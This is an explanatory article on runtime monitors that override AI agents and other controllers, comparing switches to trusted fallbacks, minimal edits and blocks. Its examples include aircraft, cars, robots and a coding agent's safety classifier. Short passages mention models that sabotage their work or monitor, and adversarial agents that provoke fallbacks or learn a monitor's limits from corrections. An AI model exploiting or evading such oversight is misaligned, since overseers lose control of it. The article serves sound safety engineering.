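# Minimal edits or a trusted fallback: how a monitor should override an AI agent

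## What a monitor does when it overrides an agent

An AI agent that writes software or runs servers can do lasting damage with one command. Many developers therefore add a monitor, a component that checks each action the agent proposes and overrides the ones it judges unsafe. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, describes an example from within the company. Somebody asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and the monitor, a classifier that reviews commands before they run, stopped it.

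Stopping the command leaves open what should happen instead. The monitor could have replaced the administrator role with a read-only one and let the agent continue, or it could have handed the job to a simple script that can grant only read-only roles. Control engineers have faced this choice between changing an action slightly and taking control away for decades, and they have worked out much of it on aircraft and robots.

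### Switch, minimal edit and block

The *agent* is the capable but unverified system whose actions the monitor checks. Control engineers call it the primary controller, and it may be a neural network, complicated flight software or a human pilot. A *trusted fallback* is a simpler system that takes control when the monitor overrides the agent. Checking and overriding an unverified controller while it operates is called *runtime assurance*.

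In a *switch*, the monitor discards the agent's action and uses the fallback's action. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a switch that saved a pilot's life. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its ground-collision avoidance system took the controls, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The fallback consists only of this roll and pull. The override is also *latched*, meaning it stays in force until a separate release condition is met, here a course clear of the ground. The standard design for such a switch is the Simplex architecture.

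A *minimal edit* replaces the agent's action with the closest action the monitor accepts as safe. The Airbus A320 does something similar near a stall. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the captain of US Airways Flight 1549 pulled back on the sidestick to raise the nose just before the aircraft came down on the Hudson River in January 2009, and the flight computer limited how far the nose could rise. The captain kept control throughout, and the aircraft carried out a weaker version of his command. The pilots did not know the limit was acting because Airbus training had not covered this effect. The A320 applies fixed limits, while research systems more often recompute the edit at each step using barrier constraints, which restrict how fast the system may approach danger.

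A *block* stops the action without replacing it. Claude Code's monitor uses blocks, leaving the agent in charge, and the agent usually finds another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking a person to approve actions, which in effect combines a block with a late handover. Blocking suits software fairly well, since a command that never runs often leaves everything as it was. It is a poor fit for moving vehicles because, as Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery*, an agent that refuses to steer a car heading fast for an obstacle can cause a crash by doing nothing.

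Other papers use different names for the same things. Control papers use the term "safety filter", which *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides into a fallback policy, a monitor and an intervention scheme. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) calls the switch "action replacement" and the minimal edit "action projection". Some words also change meaning between fields. A "supervisor" in robotics can be a verified safety controller, but Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) warn in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that in work on language models it is often just a second model that criticises the first.

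### When to intervene, and what to do then

When to override an agent and what to do instead are separate decisions, and it is easy to credit one with the effects of the other. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) separated them in simulation in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*. A robot arm under a learned controller carries a conductive object past a battery. The object can short-circuit the battery if it comes close to both terminals at once. The monitor forecasts the object's path over the next three control steps and rejects any movement that would bring it within a set margin. This margin determines when the monitor intervenes. Under a rule that keeps the object away from each terminal, doubling the margin from 20 to 40 millimetres raised the share of movements the monitor would reject from 10.9% to 41.9%.

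The researchers then fixed the rule and the margin and varied only the response, testing four options. One was to hold the arm still, which amounts to a block. Another was to retreat, moving the object away from the hazard. The other two were minimal edits. One chose from a short list of alternatives ordered by closeness to the original command, and the other searched for the closest acceptable correction. Compared with retreat, holding cut the share of completed tasks by 28 to 30 percentage points and made the arm no safer. Dangerous approaches were substantially more common with both minimal edits than with retreat.

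That is evidence against minimal edits, but it is limited. The search for the closest correction was approximate, and in 9% of interventions it found none that was acceptable, so the monitor held the arm still. Backing away from a battery is also an easy escape that many systems lack. More generally, the response mattered more than the shape of the rule that triggered it. Three differently shaped rules gave nearly the same trade-off between safety and completed tasks when Cao and colleagues tried each over its own range of margins.

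### A car approaching a wall

Timing an override is hard because an action can break no rule and still make a later breach unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Hobbs and colleagues work through the simplest example, a car driving straight at a wall.

The wall is at position 0, and x is the car's position, which is negative before the wall. The car's speed towards the wall is v, and its acceleration is u, which lies between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle). The one safety rule is that x must never rise above 0. The *constraint set* consists of all states in which no safety rule is currently being broken, so it includes every position before the wall, at any speed.

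Under full braking the car needs v units of time to stop, and covers a distance of v²/2 while doing so. The distance available is −x. The car can stop in time if −x is at least v²/2, and doubling both sides and rearranging gives the test:

h = −2x − v² ≥ 0

While v is positive, the states that pass this test make up the *safe set*: the states from which some available control keeps the system inside the constraint set for ever. The number h is twice the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Here are three cars, each 8 units from the wall:

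| Speed v | Stopping distance v²/2 | h | Result of braking fully from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 7 | stops 3.5 units short |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | stops exactly at the wall |
| 5 | 12.5 | −9 | hits the wall at speed 3 |

None of the three is breaking the rule, but the car at speed 5 will crash whether the monitor edits its action or switches to a fallback. A monitor that waits until the car leaves the constraint set will act only at the moment of impact, so it has to act while the car is still inside the safe set.

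The same formula gives the effect of each command. Since x changes at rate v and v at rate u, h changes at the rate −2v(1 + u). Suppose the car is moving at speed 4 and h is already 0. If the monitor blocks the driver's command and sends nothing, the car coasts, u is 0, and h starts falling at a rate of 8. Only full braking keeps h at 0. At the edge of the safe set, the closest acceptable command is therefore the same as the one a braking fallback would give, so in this example the two designs differ only in what they do earlier. A switch can leave the driver alone until the edge and then brake as hard as possible, whereas an edit can start reducing the throttle well before the edge.

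A switch also depends on how good its fallback is. The safe set above assumes full braking. If the fallback brakes at half strength, it needs 16 units to stop from speed 4, so the monitor must take over at twice the distance from the wall.

The distinction also applies to agents that don't drive. Pandya and colleagues consider a shopping assistant that must keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. A purchase today can leave the balance above that level and still make a shortfall next week inevitable. In an example from Bajcsy and Fisac, a chatbot helping a child prepare food recommends taking a bowl, which is harmless until the child puts a metal one in the microwave. No one-line formula for h exists in such cases, so Pandya and colleagues had to train a model by reinforcement learning to estimate how close an agent would come to failure.

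### Two meanings of "trusted"

Engineers call a fallback trusted when somebody has verified it, which means checking it against stated requirements and finding that it keeps certain safety properties. A fallback is usually easier to verify than the agent because it has less to do. For example, it may only have to stop a car, not drive it well. As Hobbs and colleagues stress, if the monitor and fallback are sound, the guarantee holds whatever the agent does, so nobody has to verify the agent. However, the guarantee covers only the rules somebody wrote down, and it holds only as far as the model of the system is right.

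AI safety researchers use "trusted" in a different sense, for a model that they judge unlikely to work against its overseers. They worry that a model may behave well in tests and then sabotage its work or its monitor when doing so would benefit it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, recommends handling a possibly misaligned model much like an untrusted insider, with restricted access, logging and audits. Developers usually trust a model in this sense because it is weak, such as a small, older model that they think is incapable of planning a deception and keeping it up.

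A system can be trusted to have no harmful intentions without being verified to behave safely, and the reverse is also possible. A small language model may have no harmful intentions and still delete the wrong database, because nobody has verified what it does with a delete command. Engineers might prove that a very capable model connected through a speed limiter never exceeds the limit, and still learn nothing about its intentions at lower speeds. Aircraft fallbacks are trusted because engineers have verified their behavior. When the fallback is itself a language model, it is usually trusted only for its intentions, and the success of aircraft fallbacks is no reason to rely on it because nobody has proved how it will behave.

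### Three criteria for comparing designs

*Conservatism* is how often, how early and how strongly a monitor interferes with actions that would have been safe. It affects safety as well as convenience, because people disable monitors that annoy them. Hobbs and colleagues report that during development of the F-16 system, one pilot indicated that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. A minimal edit is not necessarily less intrusive than a switch to a fallback. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* explains that a switch that waits for the edge of the safe set is in principle the least restrictive design, though it causes erratic motion when the agent keeps driving the system back to that edge. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) defines conservatism by the safety margin a filter leaves after acting, whatever the agent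 proposed. By that definition, harder braking counts as at least as conservative even when the car had to brake anyway, whereas the narrower definition used here counts only interference that safety did not require.

*Exploitability* is how far an agent can use the override itself to bring about outcomes the monitor was meant to prevent. Most controllers in engineering make mistakes by accident, so this question arises mainly when the agent might be an adversary. Such an agent could exploit either design. Under a switch, it can choose when the fallback takes over. For example, it could speed towards the wall to provoke full braking with a lorry close behind, a danger that h does not measure. Under a minimal edit, it keeps control and can try again, learning a little more from each correction about where the monitor's limits lie.

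*Model reliance* is how much the safety of an override depends on correct predictions and sensor readings. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, lists requirements for a safety filter that include up-to-date estimates of the system's state, with justified bounds on their error, and a fallback for when the filter fails to compute a safe action. In the car example, errors in either predictions or readings quickly become dangerous. If the speedometer reads 4 when the true speed is 5, the monitor computes h as 0 when it is really −9. If the reading is right but the road is wet and the brakes deliver half their strength, a car that should have stopped at the wall hits it at a speed of about 2.8. A cautious designer can plan for the wet road by having the monitor brake 16 units from the wall instead of 8, but it will then brake earlier than necessary on dry roads.

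## Building a monitor that hands control to a trusted fallback

The Simplex architecture began as a way to upgrade control and radar systems safely while they were running. To show why industry needed this, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a way to improve both yield and quality. The improvement needed only simple changes to the control code, but the technician who wrote the code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. The line manager persuaded the company not to adopt the improvement.

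The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the software on several computers and use the output of the majority. Sha and colleagues point out that upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect, because the rest outvote them, while upgrading a majority lets a bug in the new version bring down the system. They stopped requiring the controllers to agree. A new controller could send different commands from the old one as long as the plant stayed within stated safety limits, and a simpler "safety unit" took over if the plant went outside them. The new controller could reach the rest of the system only through the safety unit, so the unit could keep the system in safe states.

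The team demonstrated the idea on a computer balancing an inverted pendulum. They invited the audience to rewrite the control program while it ran and add any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. Three years later, in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

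Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a fast program that they cannot verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete anything, and then check that the result is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

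Physical control is harder to monitor because there may be no way to tell whether a single command is correct, but a monitor can check whether the command would leave the system in a state the fallback can handle. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software is new and complicated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The 777 is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

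### The switching algorithm

In a standard Simplex system, engineers verify the monitor and the trusted fallback but not the agent. Sha adds that they must also show that faults in the agent cannot corrupt or delay the verified parts. For example, an agent stuck in a loop could use up the processor time that the fallback needs to brake. Sha and colleagues suggest preventing this by giving the safety unit higher priority on the processor.

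Hobbs and colleagues set out the algorithm, which the monitor repeats at every control step:

1. Read the current state of the system and the agent's proposed action.
2. Use a model of the system to predict the next state if that action goes ahead.
3. Test whether the predicted state is in the safe set.
4. If it is, pass the agent's action on unchanged. If not, discard it and send the fallback's action.

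The safe set in step 3 must be one that this particular fallback can keep the system inside. The guarantee then follows by induction. When the system is in the safe set, any action that passes the test keeps it there, and so does any action by the fallback. A system that starts in the set therefore never leaves it, whatever the agent proposes.

The car approaching a wall shows the algorithm at work. Let the car start at rest at x = −1.75, with an agent that always demands full throttle, u = 1. After t seconds its speed is t and its position is −1.75 + t²/2, so the safety measure is:

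h = −2x − v² = 3.5 − 2t²

This reaches 0 after 1.32 seconds, when the car is at x = −0.875 and moving at speed 1.32. A monitor that checks continuously switches to the fallback at that moment. The car has covered half the distance to the wall and brakes as hard as it accelerates, so it takes the other half to stop and comes to rest at the wall.

Real monitors check at intervals. In the simulation by Hobbs and colleagues, the controller updates ten times a second. At 1.3 seconds h is 0.12, so the car is still safe, but another tenth of a second of throttle would lower h to −0.42. The monitor therefore brakes at 1.3 seconds, and if it keeps braking, the car stops 0.06 units short of the wall. A monitor that tested only the current state would allow the throttle at 1.3 seconds and detect the problem at 1.4. Even with full braking from then on, the car would hit the wall at a speed of about 0.65.

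The interval between checks therefore belongs in the safety proof. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues used a computer proof assistant at NASA to verify Simplex monitors for drones. In one case, a drone follows another and must brake before it gets too close. While working on the proof, they found that they could complete it only by adding an upper limit on the time between checks, equal to the time the drone needs to slow from its highest speed to its lowest.

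### Two ways to test a predicted state

One way to test a state is to compute the safe set in advance and store it, as the formula for h does for the car. Checking a state while the system runs then takes almost no time. But computing the set can become impossible for systems with many variables, and the methods that do work often find only part of the true safe set.

If the set of states proven safe is too small, the monitor switches to the fallback when it does not need to. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, explain that verification tools overestimate how far the system might stray under the fallback. These errors build up, and the tools fail to prove that some safe states are safe. The researchers therefore enlarge the set during operation. When the agent tries to leave the set, the fallback takes over as usual, but the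 software also tries to prove that the fallback could have recovered from the state the agent was heading for. If the proof succeeds, the monitor allows that state next time. If it fails, the software searches for a short sequence of commands that would lead back to the set, and adds this sequence to the fallback. The researchers tried the method on a simulated racing car.

The other way is to simulate the fallback's recovery while the system is running. Starting from the predicted next state, the monitor computes the path the system would take under the fallback. It accepts the agent's action if that path breaks no rule and ends in a small region where the system can safely remain. For a car, this may mean standing still. An aircraft that cannot stop in mid-air could circle, and a spacecraft could enter a safe orbit.

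At 1.3 seconds into the car's run, the monitor predicts that one more step of throttle would bring the car to a position of −0.77 and a speed of 1.4. Simulated braking from there ends 0.21 units beyond the wall, so the monitor rejects the throttle. The formula for h gives the same answer, and Hobbs and colleagues found that the two tests produced almost identical behaviour in this example.

Simulation suits changing surroundings because engineers can update the model without recomputing the safe set. But the longer the simulated recovery, the more small errors in the model or the starting state can make it less accurate. The monitor also checks only certain points along the path, so it could miss a brief violation between them unless designers add a margin. Many systems combine the two methods. Engineers compute a modest safe region in advance, and the monitor simulates only the path into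 it. The larger that region, the shorter the simulation can be.

### Doing without a verified fallback

A standard Simplex system needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe from every state the agent may reach. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that no direct method exists for building one when the system's dynamics are nonlinear. Their variant allows an unverified fallback, even a neural network that sometimes gives unsafe commands, because the monitor checks each of the fallback's plans before relying on it. A plan here is a sequence of commands, and the monitor always keeps one safe plan in storage. At each step:

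1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The fallback produces a plan that begins with this action and then tries to bring the system to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If it stays safe throughout, and would remain safe if the last command were repeated for ever, the monitor stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old plan.
4. The monitor sends the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the plan.

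The first command in each new plan is the agent's own, so the agent stays in control whenever the new plan passes. In the car example, each new plan would be one step of throttle, then braking to a halt, then staying put. The plan made at 1.3 seconds ends beyond the wall, so the monitor rejects it and falls back on the plan it accepted at 1.2 seconds. The car has already carried out that plan's one step of throttle, so the next command is to brake.

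Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if it starts with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. They admit that a monitor could achieve this by rejecting everything the agent proposes. They therefore also prove that the agent keeps full control if each of its actions leaves some way to safety, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. A bad fallback therefore makes the monitor more conservative but does not make the system unsafe.

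The starting plan is also much easier to supply than a verified fallback because it has to work only from the system's starting state, as Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*. In one of their simulations, fifteen F-16s had to cross a circle at the same time. When neural networks alone flew the planes, two of them collided. With the black-box monitor, all fifteen crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembled a roundabout.

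The method requires more computation while the system runs. If the monitor cannot finish checking a plan in time, it follows the stored one. Sheikhi and colleagues warn that the design is a poor choice where this happens often, because performance suffers. Engineers no longer have to trust the fallback, but they depend entirely on the monitor and its model of the system, which must be accurate, as in conventional Simplex.

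### Giving control back

After a switch, the monitor has to decide when the agent may take over again. An *unlatched* monitor returns control as soon as the agent's action passes the test. This can cause *chattering*, in which control jumps rapidly back and forth between agent and fallback. Here is what an unlatched monitor does near the end of the car's run, checking ten times a second while the agent keeps demanding full throttle:

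| Time (s) | Distance to wall | Speed | h after one more step of throttle | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.105 | 0.3 | −0.02 | brake |
| 2.4 | 0.080 | 0.2 | 0.02 | throttle |
| 2.5 | 0.055 | 0.3 | −0.12 | brake |

By 3 seconds the car has stopped, touching the wall. From then on the command alternates between full reverse and full throttle every 0.2 seconds, and the car rocks back and forth by a hundredth of a unit. The car never breaks the safety rule, but Hobbs and colleagues note that such switching can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make passengers uncomfortable.

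One remedy is hysteresis, which requires a larger safety margin to return control than to take it away. Another is to blend the two commands gradually as the system approaches the edge of the safe set. Designers can also latch the override until a release condition is met, but the choice of condition matters. If the monitor braked the car to a halt and then released it to an agent still commanding throttle, the car would lurch forward again. Releasing the car after a fixed delay would have the same problem. For some failures, it is safer to keep the override on until a human operator has investigated the cause and reset the system.

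Slagel and colleagues prove that switching back to the agent is safe as long as the release condition guarantees that the agent's usual operating condition holds again. In one of their examples, a delivery drone meets another aircraft head-on between buildings. The fallback moves the drone sideways, and the agent regains control only after the other aircraft has passed and is a set distance behind. They also prove that the fallback can meet this release condition, so it need not control the drone forever.

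### The F-16's ground-collision system

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is a latched switch that tests safety by simulation. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. These crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses from nine manoeuvres, but using only one is easier to verify and needs less computing power. Pilots also recognise this roll and pull-up from their own training,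 and Hobbs and colleagues say this made them view the system more favourably.

The developers ranked its requirements in an order that may seem odd for a safety system:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

Under the first heading, the system must not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot must also be able to interrupt a recovery. Under the second, the system must stay inactive during landings, and the pilot can turn it off or, for low flying, select a mode with smaller buffers and less protection. Because of this order, the system will sometimes do nothing when a pull-up might have prevented a crash, but Hobbs and colleagues describe the order as critical to the system's acceptance.

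To make "do not interfere" measurable, the developers defined a pull-up as a nuisance if it came before an alert pilot would have reacted. In 1995 they ran a study to find out when pilots react. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they reached the limit of what felt comfortable. After each run they rated the timing, how anxious they had felt and how aggressive the manoeuvre was. The researchers measured the timing by the "time available", which is the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. Based on the results, they decided that a pull-up with less than 1.5 seconds available would not count as a nuisance.

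Designers should therefore aim to start the recovery in the last 1.5 seconds before the time available reaches zero, since starting sooner is too early for pilots and starting after zero is too late. The height an aircraft loses in 1.5 seconds depends on the dive. In the May 2016 rescue over Arizona, the aircraft fell by an average of more than 900 feet per second, or over 1,300 feet in 1.5 seconds.

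The recording of that rescue shows why a warning would not have been enough. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student to recover at 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 and a third time at 9,000. The cockpit warning sounded just before 11,000 feet, followed by an instruction to pull up at around 8,000. The student was unconscious and could not respond. The system took over at about the time of the instructor's third call.

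Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, reports that the system's test programme, completed in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory, which helped develop it, also estimates that it can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind. The rescues are strong evidence that a verified switch can work in service, though they do not measure how often it pulls up unnecessarily. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported that Israel would soon install the system on its F-16s.

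### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The F-16 has a human pilot, but the same design could allow software to fly aircraft that regulators would otherwise not approve. The standards body ASTM wrote F3269, its first standard for runtime assurance, with unmanned aircraft in mind. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the standard focuses verification mainly on the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic. Developers can then use an agent that they could not certify by the usual methods. Black-box Simplex instead leaves the fallback unverified and checks its plans in flight.

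The standard also covers aircraft with several fallbacks, such as one to avoid the ground, one to avoid other aircraft and one to stay out of no-fly zones. An aircraft may need two of these at once. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies every rule, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Engineers can verify separate systems one at a time and have the aircraft deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, but a climb to avoid a hill might then carry the aircraft into a no-fly zone. A second edition of F3269 allows designs other than the Simplex switch.

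Even a certified switch enforces only the rules its designers gave it. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in a driving simulator by corrupting a car's high-level commands, making the car skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run out of time or fuel. A Simplex monitor that checked for collisions and road position detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. Their own monitor used the same basic steps of predicting, testing and replacing commands, but also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission within the rules. It raised the success rate to 73%.

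## Building a monitor that makes the smallest safe edit

A switch discards the agent's whole action, even when a slightly weaker version would have been safe. An *active set invariance filter* computes a minimal edit instead. At every step, it sends the action closest to the agent's among those that satisfy its safety constraints. If the agent's action already satisfies them, the filter changes nothing.

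### The optimisation problem

Hobbs and colleagues give the problem in this form:

minimise ‖u − u_agent‖² over all u in U

subject to aᵢ(s)·u + bᵢ(s) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the current state of the system, such as the position and speed of a car.
- u_agent is the action the agent proposed, and u is a candidate to replace it.
- U is the set of actions the hardware can carry out. For the car, these are accelerations from −1 to 1.
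- ‖u − u_agent‖² is the squared distance between the candidate and the agent's action.
- Each of the N inequalities is a barrier constraint, which limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set. The filter calculates aᵢ and bᵢ from the current state, so only u is unknown.

Suppose an agent tells a drone to fly at 3 metres per second towards a wall and 4 metres per second along it, and the barrier constraint allows an approach of at most 1 metre per second. The closest acceptable command reduces the approach to 1 metre per second and keeps the 4 metres per second along the wall. A fallback that makes the drone hover would stop both movements.

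When an action combines different quantities, such as steering and throttle, the designer has to decide how many degrees of steering count as much as a given change in throttle. That choice affects which safe action is closest to the one the agent proposed. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, allow for this by including weights in the distance.

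The problem is a quadratic program, meaning it minimises a squared distance under constraints that are linear in u. Standard software solves such problems quickly. In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) solved theirs in under a millisecond on small computers aboard two drones.

Editing an action requires a more detailed model than switching to a fallback. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) explains that a switch needs only a prediction of the next state, which any simulator can provide. An edit needs a formula for how fast the state is changing that separates the action's effect from the rest. The paper's software calculates the necessary derivatives automatically, because working them out by hand is slow and error-prone.

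### A barrier constraint for the car

For the car approaching a wall, the safety measure h = −2x − v² changes at the rate −2v(1 + u). Forbidding h from falling once it reaches 0 would be enough to keep the car in the safe set.

*Applied Safety Critical Control* (Gurriet, 2020) explains why this rule is impractical. The rule applies only exactly at the edge of the safe set, so the command would jump there from the agent's choice to what safety requires. It also doesn't specify what to do if a gust or a sensor error has already pushed the system outside the set.

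A barrier constraint applies everywhere. It allows h to fall, but more slowly the closer h is to 0:

rate of change of h ≥ −k·h

The *gain* k is a positive number that the designer chooses. Substituting the car's rate of change gives:

−2v(1 + u) + k·h ≥ 0

More general versions replace k·h with another function that increases with h and equals 0 when h does. For a car moving towards the wall, rearranging the constraint gives an upper limit on the acceleration:

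u ≤ k·h/(2v) − 1

The filter sends the agent's command or this limit, whichever is lower. For a car 8 units from the wall at speed 3, h is 7. With k = 1 the limit is 0.17, so the filter cuts full throttle to a slight acceleration. With k = 10 the limit is far above 1, so the filter leaves full throttle unchanged. At the same distance but speed 4, h is 0 and the limit is −1 for every k, which means full braking.

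### How the gain decides when editing starts

In the run used to test the switch, the agent demands full throttle from rest, so the speed after t seconds is t and h is 3.5 − 2t² until the filter acts. Full throttle satisfies the constraint as long as k·h is at least 4v, or:

k(3.5 − 2t²) ≥ 4t

With k = 1 this fails after 0.66 seconds, and with k = 10 after 1.23 seconds. A continuously checking switch acts at 1.32 seconds, and the filter's starting time approaches that as k grows.

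From then on the agent always wants more acceleration than the filter allows, so the filter sends the limit itself. The barrier constraint then holds with equality, and h shrinks exponentially. If editing starts at time t₀, when h has the value h₀, then:

h(t) = h₀·e^(−k(t − t₀))

With k = 1, h starts at 2.63 and halves every 0.69 seconds. With k = 10, it starts at 0.49 and halves every 0.07 seconds. The table compares both filters with a switch that brakes until the car stops and then holds it there. All three check continuously.

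| Time (s) | Switch: distance, speed | Edit with k = 10: distance, speed | Edit with k = 1: distance, speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25, 1.00 | 1.25, 1.00 | 1.27, 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.21, 0.65 | 0.21, 0.65 | 0.52, 0.59 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.14, 0.18 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.05, 0.05 |

With k = 10, the edit is almost indistinguishable from the switch. Lowering k to 1 makes the ride much gentler. The car's speed peaks at 0.83 instead of 1.32, and the filter never brakes at more than about 45% of full strength.

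The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies its constraint, which can be larger than safety requires. When the filter with k = 1 first reduces the throttle, the car could still accelerate safely for another 0.66 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues found the edits slightly more conservative than the switches in this example for the same reason. Lowering k makes control smoother but makes the filter intervene earlier.

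Neither gain brings the car to a stop, because h never reaches 0. With k = 1 the car is 0.05 units from the wall after 4 seconds, and in each further second it covers about 63% of the distance left. An agent that keeps pushing will therefore use up almost all of the safety margin, whatever the gain. If designers want the car to stay half a unit away, they have to build that distance into h, for example by setting the wall's position in the filter half a unit closer than it really is.

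### What the guarantee requires

Hobbs and colleagues state two conditions under which the filter keeps the system safe:

1. If the actions always satisfy the barrier constraints, the system stays in the safe set.
2. From every state in the safe set, at least one allowed action satisfies all the constraints.

The car meets the first condition because h can fall no faster than the exponential curve above, which never reaches 0. It meets the second because full braking makes the term −2v(1 + u) equal to 0, leaving only k·h, which is never negative in the safe set.

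A function h that allows such a constraint is called a *control barrier function*. Finding one is the hard part of building the filter. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) stresses that an arbitrary measure of safety may not qualify, particularly when the available actions are limited.

The car's distance from the wall does not work as a barrier function on its own. Distance shrinks at the rate v, which does not include acceleration, so the constraint places no limit on the agent's command. Ravaioli and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to constrain how fast the distance may shrink and then apply a second barrier constraint to that new condition. With a gain of 1, the new condition is that the car's speed must not exceed its distance from the wall.

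Now acceleration matters, but the brakes may be too weak. A car 4 units away at speed 4 obeys the new rule, but to keep obeying it, the car would have to brake at four times full strength. It needs 8 units to stop, so it will crash. The formula −2x − v² avoids this problem because it accounts for the strength of the brakes.

### When no allowed action passes

If no action satisfies every constraint, the quadratic program is *infeasible* and the filter has no action to send. Limits on the action are one cause. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) notes that widening the limits enlarges the set of states from which a solution exists. But constraints can also conflict when actions are unlimited. For example, stronger brakes will not help if one constraint requires the car to brake for the wall and another forbids it to slow down in front of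 a lorry.

The time between checks can cause infeasibility too. Suppose the filter for the car checks ten times a second and k is 20. At 1.3 seconds h is 0.12, and the constraint permits an acceleration of −0.08, which is barely any braking. That command would be safe if the filter could revise it immediately, but the car follows it for a tenth of a second, and by 1.4 seconds h has fallen to −0.12. The constraint now requires an acceleration of −1.92, almost twice what the brakes can deliver. With k = 10, the same filter keeps the car safe.

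Several methods can handle infeasibility, with different degrees of protection. One is to add *slack variables*, which let the software break a constraint but penalize it for doing so. The program then always has a solution, but *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that the resulting action may not be safe.

Gurriet proposes relaxing the gain k instead. The filter uses the designer's k where possible but may raise it, subject to a penalty, when that value leaves no acceptable action. The system may then approach the edge faster than the designer wanted, but the constraint still stops it from crossing. This works only if h describes a true safe set, from which some available action can always prevent a breach.

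The remaining option is a fallback. In theory, a filter with a ready-made formula for h doesn't need one, and Ravaioli and colleagues' software does not require one in that case. But Hobbs and colleagues advise having a backup controller for when the filter finds no solution. They also suggest switching to it whenever a disturbance pushes the system out of the safe set, provided the backup can return the system to that set. A practical edit filter therefore includes a switch, and somebody has to verify the fallback as they would for a Simplex system.

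The fallback must also take over early enough. In the example with k = 20, the program first becomes infeasible at 1.4 seconds. If the monitor applies full brakes only then, the car still hits the wall at a speed of about 0.35. Infeasibility is therefore a poor test for when to switch. Instead, the monitor could check at each step, as a Simplex monitor does, that the fallback could still recover after the edited action.

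### Building constraints from a fallback's path

Many systems have no convenient formula for h. As with the switch, engineers can get around this by simulating a fallback while the system runs. Control engineers call the result a backup control barrier function. At each step, the filter:

1. simulates the path the system would follow if the fallback took over now;
2. works out how each point on that path would move if the current state changed slightly;
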